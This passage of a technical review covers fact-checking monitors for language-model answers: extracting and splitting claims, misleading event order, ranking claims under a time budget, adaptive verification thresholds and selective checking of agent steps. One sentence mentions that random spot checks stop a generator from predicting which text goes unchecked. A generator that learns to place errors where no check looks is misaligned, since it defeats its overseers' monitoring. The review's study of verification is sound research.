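Claims also lose context that affects the verdict. Metropolitansky and Larson rewrote each claim with as much context as possible, searched for evidence on both versions and compared the verdicts. With Google search, the verdict on the original claim did not hold for the fuller version in 11.5% of Claimify's claims. In their example, a guest on a podcast about electric vehicles supports government regulation. A search for the claim "John Smith supports government regulations" might turn up evidence that he opposes regulating something else, and the verifier would then reject a true sentence.

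### Extraction already chooses what to check

Claimify discarded between 2.4% and 5.4% of sentences as too ambiguous, depending on the language model, or about one sentence in a 28-sentence answer. Suppose the medicine answer compares X with an older drug and then adds, "It has no known interactions". If "it" could mean either drug, Claimify drops the sentence, but a patient will probably assume "it" means X.

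Dropping such sentences makes sense because a verdict on the wrong reading would be misleading. Claimify's element-level score, the average of its F1 scores for verifiable and unverifiable elements, fell from 83.7 to 75.9 without the disambiguation stage and to 54.4 without the selection stage. F1 combines how much of the right material a method finds with how much of what it finds is right. But a method can score well by producing a clean list and still let through errors that matter to a reader. An ambiguous statement about safety may need a check more than a clear one about tablet colour. A monitor could at least keep the discarded sentences and mark them as unchecked.

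Selection can do more damage, because many systems treat advice as unverifiable. *Cross-lingual Biography Enrichment via Claim Extraction and Alignment* (2026) lists advice with opinions and speculation as material to filter out, Wang and colleagues remove imperative sentences, and Metropolitansky and Larson class recommendations as not verifiable. This is sensible for "Try to get more sleep", but an answer about a medicine may give the dose as an instruction, such as "Take one tablet twice a day". These filters would remove that sentence before ranking, even though it could do the most harm if wrong. The extractor would need to rewrite it as a claim about the recommended dose, which a verifier can check against the label.

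Smaller models miss more claims. *Peerify* (2026), a benchmark built from peer reviews of scientific papers, compares claim extractors and reports an F1 of 0.707 for Qwen3-4B and 0.915 for GPT-5-mini. Most of the gap comes from claims that Qwen3-4B missed. Its precision was 0.889, which, combined with its F1, implies that it found only about 59% of the claims. *Peerify* used it anyway because there was a lot of text to process and the larger models cost more. Much the same tradeoff applies to a monitor running beside a fast generator. A larger model could list the claims and a small one could check them, but then the larger model would also have to keep up with the generator.

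Extraction also takes time. Claimify uses a language model at each of its three stages, so 28 sentences need up to 84 rounds of processing before the verifier checks any claims. VeriScore's prompt includes the sentence after the one being split, which puts extraction at least 0.4 seconds behind the generator. A monitor that leaves out the following sentence would start sooner but misread more pronouns.

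### Why the best claim size depends on the verifier

Short claims are easier to judge, but every additional claim is another opportunity for a false alarm. Most systems accept a sentence only if the verifier supports every claim in it. Suppose the verifier wrongly rejects a true claim with probability *e*, independently each time. A true sentence split into *m* claims then passes with probability

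$$(1-e)^m.$$

If *e* is 5%, a true sentence passes 90% of the time when split in two and 66% of the time when split in eight. Splitting helps only if the smaller claims reduce the verifier's mistakes by enough to make up for this.

Splitting a claim into smaller ones often doesn't improve accuracy when the verifier is strong. *MiniCheck* (2024) found almost no change in GPT-4's performance when it checked the two to four facts in a claim separately, although this cost two to four times as much. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) reports a similar result with a much newer model, Qwen3.5-397B. On a set of short claims with the evidence supplied, the model reached an F1 of 86.2 without splitting, 83.6 with VeriScore's claims and 81.1 with bare triples of subject, relation and object. TriQua's own method, which keeps a simple core statement and attaches each condition as a separate label,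 scored 85.9. The labels let the verifier mark "twice a day" as wrong without rejecting the rest of the dose. The method still lost accuracy by rejecting true claims, because one refuted part was enough to reject the whole claim. The experiment did not include search, where a narrow claim might make a better query.

Smaller verifiers differ from one another. In *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification*, Lu, Ziems and colleagues (2025) took atomic facts that people had extracted for FActScore and repeatedly merged them in pairs to get claims containing 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 facts. They call the base-2 logarithm of this number the claim's atomicity, so a four-fact claim has an atomicity of 2. For each size they measured the verifier's confidence, which is the gap between the probabilities it assigns to "true" and "false". Confidence had a correlation of 0.88 with accuracy.

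When given retrieved passages as evidence, Llama-3 8B was most confident about claims containing one fact, an older 7-billion-parameter Llama about claims containing two, and a 3-billion-parameter T5 trained for fact-checking about claims containing four. The smallest model was most confident about the largest claims, so a designer cannot infer the right claim size from the verifier's size.

Lu and colleagues then trained a small program to decide, claim by claim, whether to split further. The program was rewarded for increasing the verifier's confidence. On two-fact and four-fact claims from the search engine Perplexity, accuracy rose by 12 percentage points on average. On ChatGPT's claims, confidence also rose, but accuracy did not. For four-fact claims checked with retrieved passages, accuracy was 65%, compared with 81–89% for four fixed splitting prompts. The fixed prompts' scores may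 overstate how well they worked, because in six of the eight comparisons without retrieval, all four scored exactly 83.5%, which suggests that the verifier was giving every claim the same verdict. Still, the result shows that a splitter rewarded for raising confidence can learn to produce claims that the verifier judges confidently but wrongly.

Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues (2026), in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification*, rewarded correct verdicts instead. They first trained Llama-3.1 8B to imitate how the 405-billion-parameter version splits text. Then they used reinforcement learning with separate rewards for correct formatting, for bringing the verifier's judgement close to the known answer, and for meeting a checklist of qualities such as keeping all necessary conditions. The verifier was a 7-billion-parameter model from the MiniCheck family. The scores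 below are F1 averaged over accurate and inaccurate texts in six test settings.

| Decomposer | Claims per text | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| FActScore prompt, 8B model | 22.9 | 65.5 |
| VeriScore prompt, 8B model | 8.3 | 69.8 |
| Lu and colleagues' method, 70B model | 1.7 | 65.9 |
| New prompt, untrained 405B model | 8.7 | 71.1 |
| New prompt, trained 8B model | 8.1 | 71.8 |

The trained small model did about as well as an untrained one fifty times its size, which is encouraging for a monitor that has to run on little compute. The comparison with Lu and colleagues' method is less clean because that method used its own verifier. But its results on long Copilot answers show how easy it is to miss a false detail when a coarse claim covers half an answer. The method recognised 94% of the accurate answers and only 8% of the inaccurate ones, while the trained model recognised 61% and 50%.

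Part of the gain depends on using the decomposer with the verifier it was trained with. When Magomere and colleagues substituted a different 8-billion-parameter verifier, F1 fell in five of the six settings, for example from 78.6 to 63.3 for multi-sentence claims by ChatGPT and from 59.2 to 18.7 for the long Copilot answers. The new verifier may also be worse at those tasks. The trained decomposer still beat its untrained version in five settings, so much of what it learned carried over. Training on the verifier's judgement without the checklist led to fewer, coarser claims and lowered F1 from 68.6 to 64.9 on a set of general-knowledge answers. Anyone who replaces a monitor's verifier should therefore test the decomposer again.

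Claim size also affects how much searching is needed. In *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026) split 399 rumours from Twitter into 1,169 smaller claims, and annotators marked the evidence for each one. Splitting helped when the verifier was given each small claim with its own evidence. When the same general evidence was repeated after every claim, splitting did not help and often hurt. A monitor that can run only one search per sentence may do better to leave the sentence whole.

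Wang and colleagues vary the size of the claims they check from sentence to sentence. Their system draws a graph of the people, things and quantities in a sentence, with a line between any two that the sentence connects. If the graph is in one piece and no two points are more than three steps apart, the verifier judges the whole sentence. Otherwise it judges the connections separately and searches again for any it can't settle. With GPT-4o-mini, this cut the share of sentences needing the second search from 59% to 21%, with no loss of accuracy. The system separated supported from unsupported sentences about as well as VeriScore on the sentences both covered, and it used 26 model calls per answer, compared with VeriScore's 45.

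### True statements in a misleading order

A text can mislead even if every claim extracted from it is true. *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (Zheng, Lapata and Pan, 2025) introduces MontageLie, a benchmark that tests whether automatic evaluators notice this. It uses 1,303 long television transcripts and book passages, each with a correct summary. GPT-4o-mini listed the events in each summary, a program shuffled them, and GPT-4o-mini wrote a new summary in which they happen in the shuffled order. In one correct summary, a man is violent, his girlfriend leaves him, and she later goes out with someone else. In the shuffled version, she goes out with someone else first, which seems to provoke the violence.

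Zheng, Lapata and Pan made four such lies per source and set the difficulty of each by the share of event pairs whose order it reverses. The easiest lies reverse 80–90% of the pairs and the hardest reverse 5–15%. For example, a story with five events has ten pairs, so swapping two neighbouring events reverses 10% of them and produces one of the hardest lies.

FActScore reached an AUC of 50.45 out of 100, where guessing would give 50. Its formula explains why. If *v*(*c<sub>i</sub>*) is 1 when the source supports claim *c<sub>i</sub>* and 0 when it does not, the score for *n* claims is

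$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} v(c_i).$$

The score does not depend on the order of the claims. An accurate summary and a version with its events shuffled yield the same claims, so they get the same score. Neither a perfect verifier nor a larger budget would help, because each claim is correct on its own.

AlignScore, which judges whole sentences, did slightly better at 56.63. GPT-4o-mini, reading the full summary against the full source, was the best existing evaluator, but it still scored only 64.23. Qwen3-32B scored 63.49 and Qwen3-4B 57.90. All models below 4 billion parameters scored close to 50, so a very small monitor would probably not detect a false order even if it read the whole text.

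The remedy that Zheng, Lapata and Pan propose, DoveScore, checks the order as well as the facts. It separates events, such as "Dr. Lin submitted her resignation", from descriptions that hold at any time, such as "Octopuses have three hearts". It verifies both kinds against the source. Then it arranges the correct events once as they occurred in the source and once as they occur in the summary, and calculates the share of pairs in the same order. The final score is

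$$\alpha\, S_E\, S_{EO} + (1-\alpha)\, S_D,$$

where *S<sub>E</sub>* and *S<sub>D</sub>* are the shares of events and descriptions that are correct, *S<sub>EO</sub>* is the order score and α is the proportion of facts that are events. Take a summary with eight events and two descriptions, all correct, in which 60% of the event pairs are in the right order. FActScore would give it 1, and DoveScore gives it 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2, or 0.68.

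With GPT-4o-mini, DoveScore's AUC was 65.25, which is 14.8 points above FActScore with the same model but only one point above giving GPT-4o-mini the whole text. On the hardest lies, DoveScore did slightly worse than whole-text reading (57.9 against 58.6). Most of the benefit over FActScore thus comes from looking at the claims together, which both DoveScore and whole-text reading do.

The whole-text scores come from models released in 2024 and 2025, and no published study has repeated the test with newer ones. Current models may well be much better at comparing a summary with its source. FActScore would still fail with any model because its formula ignores order.

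### Which of the four errors reach the list

The invented trial should still be checkable after extraction if its identifying details stay together. A search can test the claim "The 2021 Lisbon trial of X found fewer headaches." If a splitter reduces it to "a trial of X took place," the resulting claim is probably true of another trial.

The wrong dose remains in the extracted claims if the answer states it as a fact, the claim includes the patient group, and the decomposer does not quietly correct it. If the answer phrases the dose as an instruction, selection may drop it. The statement about drug interactions is easy to extract if the extractor can identify which drug "it" refers to.

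If extractors are as likely to list false statements as true ones, Claimify would list an average of 2.6 of these three errors, and VeriScore 1.7. A 4-billion-parameter extractor with the recall implied by *Peerify* would list about 1.8. No one has measured whether errors are harder to extract than other content.

The false causal link almost certainly does not reach the list of claims. The extractor turns the two sentences into "A group of patients began taking X" and "The patients' headaches stopped", and both are true. DoveScore would not catch the error either, because the events did happen in that order. To check the link, the monitor would need an extractor that writes down the unstated claim "X stopped the patients' headaches". The usual quality standard discourages this. Metropolitansky and Larson require every extracted claim to be true whenever the source text is true, so an extractor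 that drew this false claim from a true text would score worse on their test.

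## Rules for ranking claims under a budget

Even a good extractor produces more claims than the monitor can check. Claimify would list about 34 claims from the medicine answer, but the budget covers 12. The monitor can rank claims by public interest, the generator's uncertainty, possible harm or how much later text depends on them, and each rule would pick a different 12.

### Public interest

Fact-checkers use the term check-worthiness for how much a claim deserves checking by a stated standard, often public interest. ClaimBuster was the first system to detect check-worthy claims, according to *Automated Fact-Checking for Assisting Human Fact-Checkers* (2021). *A Benchmark Dataset of Check-worthy Factual Claims* (Arslan, Hassan and colleagues, 2020) describes its training data, 23,533 sentences spoken by candidates in US presidential debates. Trained coders sorted the sentences into three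 classes. They labeled 24% check-worthy, meaning that the sentence makes a factual claim whose truth the general public would want to know, such as "My opponent opposed the missile defenses." Another 10% were unimportant factual sentences, which make claims that few people would care to check, such as "I was Governor of Georgia for four years." The remaining 66% were opinions, promises and other sentences without a factual claim.

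The CheckThat! research competition has included a check-worthiness task since 2018. *The CLEF-2026 CheckThat! Lab* (2026) still treats this task as the first step of fact-checking and describes it as deciding whether "human effort should be allocated" to a claim. ClaimBuster ranks sentences by giving each one a score, but *Towards Automated Factchecking* (2018) points out that someone must then choose a cut-off. A monitor with a fixed budget does not need a cut-off because it takes the 12 highest-scoring claims.

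People agree only moderately on which claims are worth checking. Agreement is usually measured with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. *WildClaims* (Joko, Amirshahi and colleagues, 2025) studied check-worthiness in ChatGPT's answers from real conversations. Two annotators reached a kappa of 0.58 on claims extracted with VeriScore's method and 0.67 on claims extracted with a simpler prompt. Automatic labels varied more. Two GPT-4.1 prompts from earlier research marked 52% and 91% of the same VeriScore claims as check-worthy. The stricter prompt found half of the claims that people considered check-worthy, and the looser one found 91%.

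A small monitor may be no worse than a larger one at choosing which claims to check. *When Hate Meets Facts* (2026) compared 12 models with a human annotator, and the larger models agreed with the annotator no better than the small and medium-sized ones. The best, a 32-billion-parameter model, reached a kappa of 0.48 when labeling claims as check-worthy or not.

In technical text, though, the check-worthy label may barely separate claims. *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?* (2026) had two annotators label 20 claims on each of several scientific topics. On medical uses of exosomes from stem cells, they agreed on 85% of the claims, yet kappa was 0. Both had marked the same 17 claims as check-worthy, so chance alone would have produced about as much agreement. The label may also leave too many claims in the medicine answer. VeriScore would list about 22 claims from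 it, and if 64% are check-worthy, as in Joko and colleagues' sample, 14 would remain for 12 checks.

Public interest in a claim also depends little on whether the claim is false or how much it could harm the reader. The prompt in *MultiCW* (2026), a dataset for training check-worthiness detectors, excludes any claim that lacks "impact on a lot of people". A monitor that followed this prompt could skip a claim about the dose of a rarely prescribed medicine because it affects few people, even though the reader who asked may be about to take the medicine.

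### The generator's uncertainty

Ranking by uncertainty directs checks to claims that are likely to be false. *A Stitch in Time Saves Nine* (Varshney, Yao and colleagues, 2023) describes an early system of this kind, built around GPT-3.5. After each sentence, the system lists the key concepts, such as a birth year or a place, and scores each one by the lowest probability that the generator gave to any of its tokens. An average would hide the uncertainty, because a model that is unsure which president to name may give "Joe" a low probability and then "Biden" a very high one. The system searches the web for the uncertain concepts, starting with the least probable, and repairs the sentence before generation continues.

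Varshney and colleagues had the model write about 150 topics and checked the first five sentences on each by hand. Lower concept probability went with more errors, but the signal was weak. They measured how well it identified false sentences using the area under a precision-recall curve, which is roughly the share of flagged sentences that are false, averaged over all cut-offs. Ranking by concept probability scored 0.62. A random order would score about 0.48, the share of all checked sentences that were false.

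The full system reduced the share of false sentences from 47.5% to 14.5%. Its often-cited recall of about 88% comes from a test in which it checked every concept, not only the uncertain ones, and also rejected 32% of the correct concepts. The recall figure therefore measures the quality of the checks, not how many errors would survive if a budget limited the checks to uncertain concepts.

Later work found many errors that such a ranking would put near the bottom. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) selected questions that a model repeatedly answered correctly. They then put the same questions in a slightly different setting, for instance in the voice of a child asking for help with a school project, and kept the wrong answers. Between 10% and 40% of these errors were above the certainty threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Many correct answers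 fell below it, so a monitor that followed the ranking would also waste checks on them. A later paper, *HACK* (2025), reports that 9–43% of such errors were high-certainty.

Training a model to follow instructions made it more certain of its errors. About 20% of errors had a probability of at least 0.5 in the base version of Mistral 7B, and at least 0.9 in the instruction-trained version. A 27-billion-parameter model was as certain of its errors as a 9-billion-parameter one, or slightly more so. These models are small by current standards, and the percentages cover only errors on questions the model could otherwise answer. Simhi and colleagues excluded misconceptions that a model holds consistently, which would probably also come with high certainty.

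The generator's tone cannot replace its token probabilities as a measure of confidence. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that training and grading reward a model for guessing when it is unsure, so a guess can sound like knowledge. This matters for an outside monitor because some providers do not release token probabilities. Even with perfect probabilities, ranking by doubt alone would put a doubtful claim about a tablet's colour above a slightly less doubtful claim about its dose, although a wrong dose could do more harm.

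### Harm and dependence

Ranking by harm corrects that last fault. Harm here means the damage done if the claim is false and the reader believes it. Fact-checkers often use the word differently. The survey *Claim Detection for Automated Fact-checking* (2024) defines harmful claims as those that harm society, and lists them separately from check-worthy ones. By that definition, a wrong dose in a private conversation hardly counts.

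A rule that ranks claims only by harm would use nearly every check on drug doses, interactions and warnings. A strong generator probably gets most of these right, since they appear on the drug's label. An invented trial would rank low, even though models often invent citations. Harm also depends on the reader. A missed interaction with blood thinners is dangerous only to someone who takes them, and the monitor may not have that information about the reader.

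Ranking by dependence gives priority to claims that later text will build on. If the medicine answer assigns X to the wrong class of drugs, the later statements about X's side effects and interactions may all be wrong. Varshney and colleagues found that a sentence was more often false when an earlier sentence was false, and that this difference grew from the second sentence to the fifth. Part of the difference is probably due to topics the model knew poorly, as with the derailed answers in Ko and colleagues' experiment.

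During generation, the monitor also has to predict which claims the unwritten text will depend on. Ranking claims this way can miss some of the worst errors, because nothing else depends on them. For example, a wrong dose in the final sentence would rank last.

### A score that combines them

A designer can combine these considerations by estimating how much harm each second of checking prevents. Let *p* be the probability that a claim is false, *h* the harm if it is false and reaches the reader, *r* the chance that the monitor would recognise the error if it checked, and *t* the seconds a check takes. Without a check, the expected harm is *ph*. A check removes a share *r* of it, so the harm prevented per second is

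$$\text{priority} = \frac{p\,h\,r}{t}.$$

Dependence can enter through *h*, by adding the harm from later claims that would go wrong as well.

If checks could be split freely, the monitor would do best to work down the list from the highest score, because moving a second from a lower-scoring claim to a higher-scoring one would always prevent more harm. Real checks can't be split, so the monitor may have a few seconds left over, too few for the next check. The loss is small when checks are short compared with the budget.

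Here are invented values for three of the errors in the medicine answer:

| Claim | *p* | *h* | *r* | *t* | Expected harm | Harm a check prevents | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The clinical trial exists | 0.30 | 20 | 0.9 | 3 s | 6 | 5.4 | 1.8 |
| The dose is twice a day | 0.05 | 100 | 0.8 | 4 s | 5 | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| There are no known interactions | 0.20 | 60 | 0.2 | 10 s | 12 | 2.4 | 0.24 |

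With seven seconds, the monitor checks the trial and the dose, which removes 9.4 of the 23 units of expected harm. Of the 13.6 that remain, 12 come from the claim about interactions. That claim has the largest expected harm, but it ranks last because the monitor is slow and unreliable at judging claims that something does not exist. Another ten seconds would let the monitor check it too, but would remove only 2.4 more units.

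The remedy is escalation, which means passing a claim to a slower, more reliable checker. Suppose this checker has a full database of interactions, takes 20 seconds and catches the error 90% of the time. It would prevent 10.8 units of harm, more than the other two checks together, but its score would be 10.8/20, or 0.54, the lowest of the three. So if the slow checker shares a time budget with the other checks, ranking by priority will keep postponing it.

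Escalation therefore needs its own rule, such as escalating any claim whose remaining harm after the monitor's own check, *ph*(1 − *r*), exceeds a limit. The remaining harm is 0.6 for the trial, 1.0 for the dose and 9.6 for the interactions, so a limit of 5 would escalate only the interactions. The slow check can run alongside the others, but it may finish after the answer does.

The score also ignores false alarms. If the monitor rejects a true claim with probability *f*, and a rejection does damage *d*, the benefit of a check falls to

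$$p\,h\,r - (1-p)\,f\,d.$$

For the dose, suppose the false-alarm rate *f* is 5%. If a false alarm only adds a warning that worries the reader, its harm *d* is 20, and the check prevents a net 3.05 units of harm. If a false alarm replaces the right dose with a wrong one, *d* is 100, and the check causes 4.75 units of harm while preventing 4. A monitor that rewrites text should therefore leave some claims alone even when it has time to check them.

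A designer could estimate *r* and *f* by planting errors in sample answers, and measure *t* directly. Estimates of *p* and *h* will be cruder. If *p*, *h* and *r* are each off by a factor of two, the score may be off by a factor of eight, enough to reverse even the order of the trial and the interactions. A rough ranking can still be useful. In You's analysis, which gave the ceiling on hit rates described earlier, the gain from scoring every item and verifying those at the top grows at the same rate as the ceiling when the score carries very little information. But when the budget covers only a small fraction of the items, the gain is large only if a few items score far above the rest.

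### Two thresholds

Selective Strong Verification (SSV) decides which responses to send to a strong checker without ranking them. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) assumes a weak checker that scores each response between 0 and 1, and a strong checker, such as a human expert, whose verdict it treats as correct. SSV accepts responses that score above an upper threshold, rejects those below a lower one, and sends the rest to the strong checker.

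Kiyani and colleagues prove that this arrangement is optimal if the weak checker is calibrated, meaning that 70% of the responses it scores at 0.7 are correct, and so on. Count the cost of one strong check as 1, and let wrongly accepting a response cost *a* and wrongly rejecting one cost *b*. The best action is the cheapest of the three, at a cost of

$$\min\{\,1,\ a(1-w),\ b\,w\,\}.$$

With *a* = 10 and *b* = 5, the system should accept responses that the weak checker scores above 0.9, reject those below 0.2 and send the rest to the strong checker. This saves checks only when scores are close to 0 or 1, which calibration doesn't guarantee. If 70% of all responses are correct, a weak checker that always answers 0.7 is perfectly calibrated, but every response goes to the strong checker.

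Real checkers may be badly calibrated, so SSV adjusts its thresholds as it runs. The designer chooses a target, such as accepting at most 15% of wrong responses without a strong check. Each time the strong checker finds a wrong response, the upper threshold rises by 0.85 of a step if the response scored above it and falls by 0.15 of a step otherwise. These movements cancel out when 15% of wrong responses score above the threshold. The lower threshold works the same way for correct responses.

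This works only if the system sometimes catches its confident mistakes. If the upper threshold is so low that nearly every response passes, the strong checker receives almost none of them, so wrong responses go undetected and the threshold stays where it is. SSV therefore sends a small random share of its confident decisions to the strong checker. If that share is one in ten, each correction counts ten times, to account for the nine that went unchecked. Random checks can also keep a generator from predicting which text will go unchecked, but SSV uses them for feedback.

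The guarantee requires no assumptions about the questions, the generator or the weak checker. After *N* wrong responses, with probability at least 1 − δ, the share that SSV has accepted without a strong check is at most

$$\alpha + \frac{1+2\eta/q}{\eta N} + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln(4/\delta)}{Nq}} + \frac{\ln(4/\delta)}{3Nq},$$

where α is the target, η the step size and *q* the smallest chance of a random strong check. The terms after α are slack, and they shrink slowly. With *q* = 0.1, η = 0.05 and δ = 0.05, the slack is 0.35 after 1,000 wrong responses and 0.10 after 10,000. A target of 15% thus guarantees only 50% at first and 25% later. If a monitor applied SSV to single claims and met four errors per answer, it would need 250 answers to reach the first figure and 2,500 to reach the second.

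In Kiyani and colleagues' experiments, the error rates settled near the 15% target much sooner than the formula guarantees. On small Sudoku puzzles, where the system checked each digit as the model proposed it, the system solved 33.6% of puzzles with only the weak checker and 44.2% when it sent every digit to the strong checker, which took 5.32 strong checks per puzzle. With both error targets at 1%, SSV solved 43.1% with 2.87 strong checks per puzzle, keeping about 90% of the improvement with 54% of the strong checks. The reduction in strong checks was smaller on the hardest mathematics problems, where the weak scores were less decisive. Accuracy there was 60% with 2 strong checks per problem, compared with 63.5% with 2.8.

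Unlike a ranking, SSV fixes the error rates instead of the budget, so the number of strong checks varies rather than the number of missed errors. It counts every error as equally bad, and its guarantee is an average over everything it judges. A monitor could therefore meet a 15% target while accepting most false claims about drug interactions, as long as it did well on more common kinds of claim. SSV also judges whole responses or reasoning steps, and nobody has tested it on the separate claims within an answer.

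### A pool of weak checkers

One weak checker may suit easy questions but not hard ones. Hajihashemi and Shen (2026), in *Online Verification of Language Model Responses Under Cost Constraints*, present OMVV, which chooses among several. Each checker has its own pair of thresholds and a weight that sets how often the system picks it. When the strong checker gives a verdict, the system calculates a loss for the weak checker it used:

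$$\lambda\,(s-g)^2 + (1-\lambda)\,c.$$

Here *s* is the checker's score, *g* is 1 if the response was correct and 0 if not, *c* is the checker's price, and λ sets the balance between accuracy and price. Checkers with lower losses gain weight. OMVV also adjusts each score based on how many of the generator's other answers to the same question agree with the one being scored.

Hajihashemi and Shen prove an error-rate guarantee like SSV's, again with slack that shrinks as evidence accumulates. They also prove that expected total loss exceeds the best single checker's by an amount that grows no faster than the square root of the number of rounds, so the average excess per round tends to zero.

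The experiment tested a pool of two small models, with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, on answers by GPT-4o-mini. The weak checks cost 10% and 20% as much as a strong one. The table gives the share of wrong responses that each system accepted. The target was at most 20%.

| Task | SSV with the 1.5B model | SSV with the 3B model | OMVV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 76.6% | 58.5% | 16.5% |
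| Logic puzzles | 55.6% | 83.6% | 18.4% |
| Trivia questions | 40.3% | 32.5% | 19.9% |
| Algebra | 48.1% | 25.6% | 13.8% |

SSV missed the target every time. This is consistent with its guarantee, which allows a lot of slack on tests this small (at most 600 problems with five answers each). OMVV also solved 2.8 to 10.5 percentage points more problems than the better of the two SSV versions and cost 2–10% less than the cheaper one.

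On the competition problems, both models scored wrong answers at about 0.83 on average, so a small checker's confidence can be a poor sign that an answer is correct. Agreement among the five answers supplied a second signal, and the experiment does not separate its effect from that of choosing between checkers. A monitor that watches a single answer being written has no other answers to compare. The routing did respond to difficulty, with OMVV using the cheaper model for 55% of the easy mathematics problems and 19% of the hard ones.

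OMVV also makes random strong checks on confident decisions, but it uses the verdicts only to adjust itself, so an accepted response stays accepted even if a check shows it is wrong. A monitor that protects readers should act on the verdict, as SSV does.

### Whether placement matters more than quantity

Software agents provide the most direct test of where checks should go. Zou, Chennareddy and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-VERIFIER*, studied a model called MiniMax-M2.7 as it fixed 500 real software bugs, one action at a time. In this setting, a check means generating several alternative actions and choosing the best. A preliminary experiment, in which MiniMax itself chose among five candidates, varied which steps received a check:

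| Steps checked | Share of all steps | Change in bugs fixed, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Every fifth step | 21% | −0.5 |
| Exploring the code | 41% | +0.5 |
| Writing the fix | 9% | +0.7 |
| Testing the fix | 33% | +0.9 |
| Finishing and submitting | 4% | +1.1 |
| All steps | 100% | +0.5 |

The fewest checks gave the largest gain. The result also goes against ranking by dependence, since the whole attempt builds on the exploration steps, yet checking them helped less than checking the last steps. But these are single runs, and the results without any checks varied by about 1.4 points from run to run. The best and worst rows differ by 1.6 points, or eight bugs.

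Zou and colleagues then trained a 4-billion-parameter model, SWE-Verifier, to score each proposed action and request alternatives only when the score is low. It requested alternatives at 3.4% of steps and raised the share of bugs fixed from 75.5% to 77.2%, at 1.09 times the cost of no checking. An untrained model of the same size that chose among alternatives at every step reached 76.4% at 2.26 times the cost. SWE-Verifier also raised the result for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a generator it had not trained on, from 72.6% to 74.3%. However, the reported costs exclude running SWE-Verifier, which reads every action to pick the 3.4%.

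A further comparison on 202 of the bugs nearly isolates the effect of when the small model asks for alternatives. That was its only decision, and MiniMax chose among the alternatives in both arms. The trained model asked at 5.1% of steps, and the agent fixed 73.3% of the bugs. The untrained model asked at 5.4% of steps, and the agent fixed 71.1%. The trained model did better, as expected, but the difference is smaller than the variation between runs. The comparison also suggests that a monitor could split the work, with a small model finding the doubtful places and a larger one judging them.

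On the same 202 bugs, checking more steps could make results worse. One trained version fixed 72.3% of the bugs when it checked 0.5% of steps, but 67.2% when it checked all of them, below the 68.5% fixed without any checks. Zou and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to compare very different actions, while the alternatives in actual use often differed only slightly.

In *Think Again or Think Longer?*, Dip, Zhou and Zhang (2026) found the same danger in question answering. They had Qwen3-4B answer a question, test its answer in at least two ways and change it only if a test failed. On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, checking every answer lowered accuracy from 76.5% to 72.3%. The model changed 5.9% of all answers from right to wrong, which means it corrected only about 1.8%. A separate monitor with outside evidence might do better, since this model could check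 answers only against its own knowledge.

On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, checking every answer left accuracy unchanged at 93.4%, while a trained selector that sent only 3% of answers for checking raised it to 94.5%. In 38 of 1,319 cases, the model had run out of space before finishing, and checking raised accuracy on those from 15.8% to 52.6%. But checking all the finished answers lowered their accuracy from 95.7% to 94.6%, because so few were wrong that false alarms outweighed repairs. Selectors that used only simple signals, such as whether the answer had been cut off, did almost as well as trained language models.

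Selective checking does not always improve accuracy, though. On harder mathematics problems, Dip and colleagues' selective method checked 48% of answers and reached 76.3% accuracy, not measurably better than the 75.5% from checking all of them. It did reduce the share of all answers that changed from right to wrong, from 2.2% to 1.0%. *BudgetVerify* shows a similar pattern for questions about company reports. With six generators, the first checks brought most of the improvement, later ones added less, and some errors remained even after the most expensive check.

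Dip and colleagues also compared checking with raising the token limit for the model's first attempt. Raising it from 4,096 to 8,192 tokens gave 76.0% on the harder problems, about the same as selective checking, and used 28% fewer tokens in total. Part of a verification budget may therefore be better used on the generator, although a higher limit, like rollback, probably would not fix a wrong dose.

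## Deciding whether the evidence settles a claim

Once the monitor has chosen a claim and searched for evidence, it must decide what that evidence establishes. There are four possible results:

| Result | Claim about medicine X | Evidence found |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | It comes in 50 mg tablets | The label lists 50 mg tablets |
| Refuted | The usual dose is twice a day | The label gives the dose as once a day |
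| Insufficient | It has no known interactions | A page on side effects that does not mention other drugs |
| Conflicting | It works within an hour | One trial found relief within an hour, another found none |

A claim can be undecided because the evidence is insufficient or because it conflicts. Another search may settle a claim that lacks evidence. When good sources disagree, more searching may only turn up more disagreement, so the monitor has to weigh the sources or tell the reader that they differ.

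Not all benchmarks draw these distinctions. FEVER, a large set of claims that people wrote from Wikipedia pages, has three labels: "supported", "refuted" and "not enough information". It has no label for conflicting evidence, so Pavlíček and colleagues counted a "conflicting" verdict on a FEVER claim as "not enough information". AVeriTeC contains 4,568 real claims from 50 fact-checking organisations, with web evidence written as questions and answers. Its fourth label, "conflicting evidence/cherrypicking", also covers claims that are technically true but leave out important context. HoVer, whose claims need facts from several Wikipedia pages, merges "refuted" and "not enough information" into "not supported", so a monitor trained on its labels could not distinguish a wrong dose from a dose it had failed to look up.

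Qiu, Han and Huang (2026), in *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency*, point out that "not enough information" describes a claim together with a particular set of evidence, not the claim alone. A page on side effects leaves the statement about interactions undecided, while a page that lists an interaction with blood thinners refutes it.

### Whether models notice that something is missing

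Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2022), in *Fact Checking with Insufficient Evidence*, took claims that three models had judged correctly from complete evidence. They then deleted a sentence or an optional phrase, such as a date, number or adverb, from the evidence so that the rest still read naturally. For example, one claim dates the film *Colombiana* to 1 October 2001, and the evidence gives 1 October 2011. Without the year, the evidence no longer refutes the claim.

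Annotators then decided whether the remaining evidence was enough. In 1,000 cases where all three models still gave a definite verdict, the annotators found the evidence insufficient in 430. In another 1,000 where all three had switched to "not enough information", the annotators agreed in 972. So the models were nearly always right when they all switched, but they often gave a definite verdict without enough evidence. They detected a missing date 63% of the time and a missing adverb only 21% of the time. Missing sentences were hardest to detect in HoVer, where the evidence comes from several pages.

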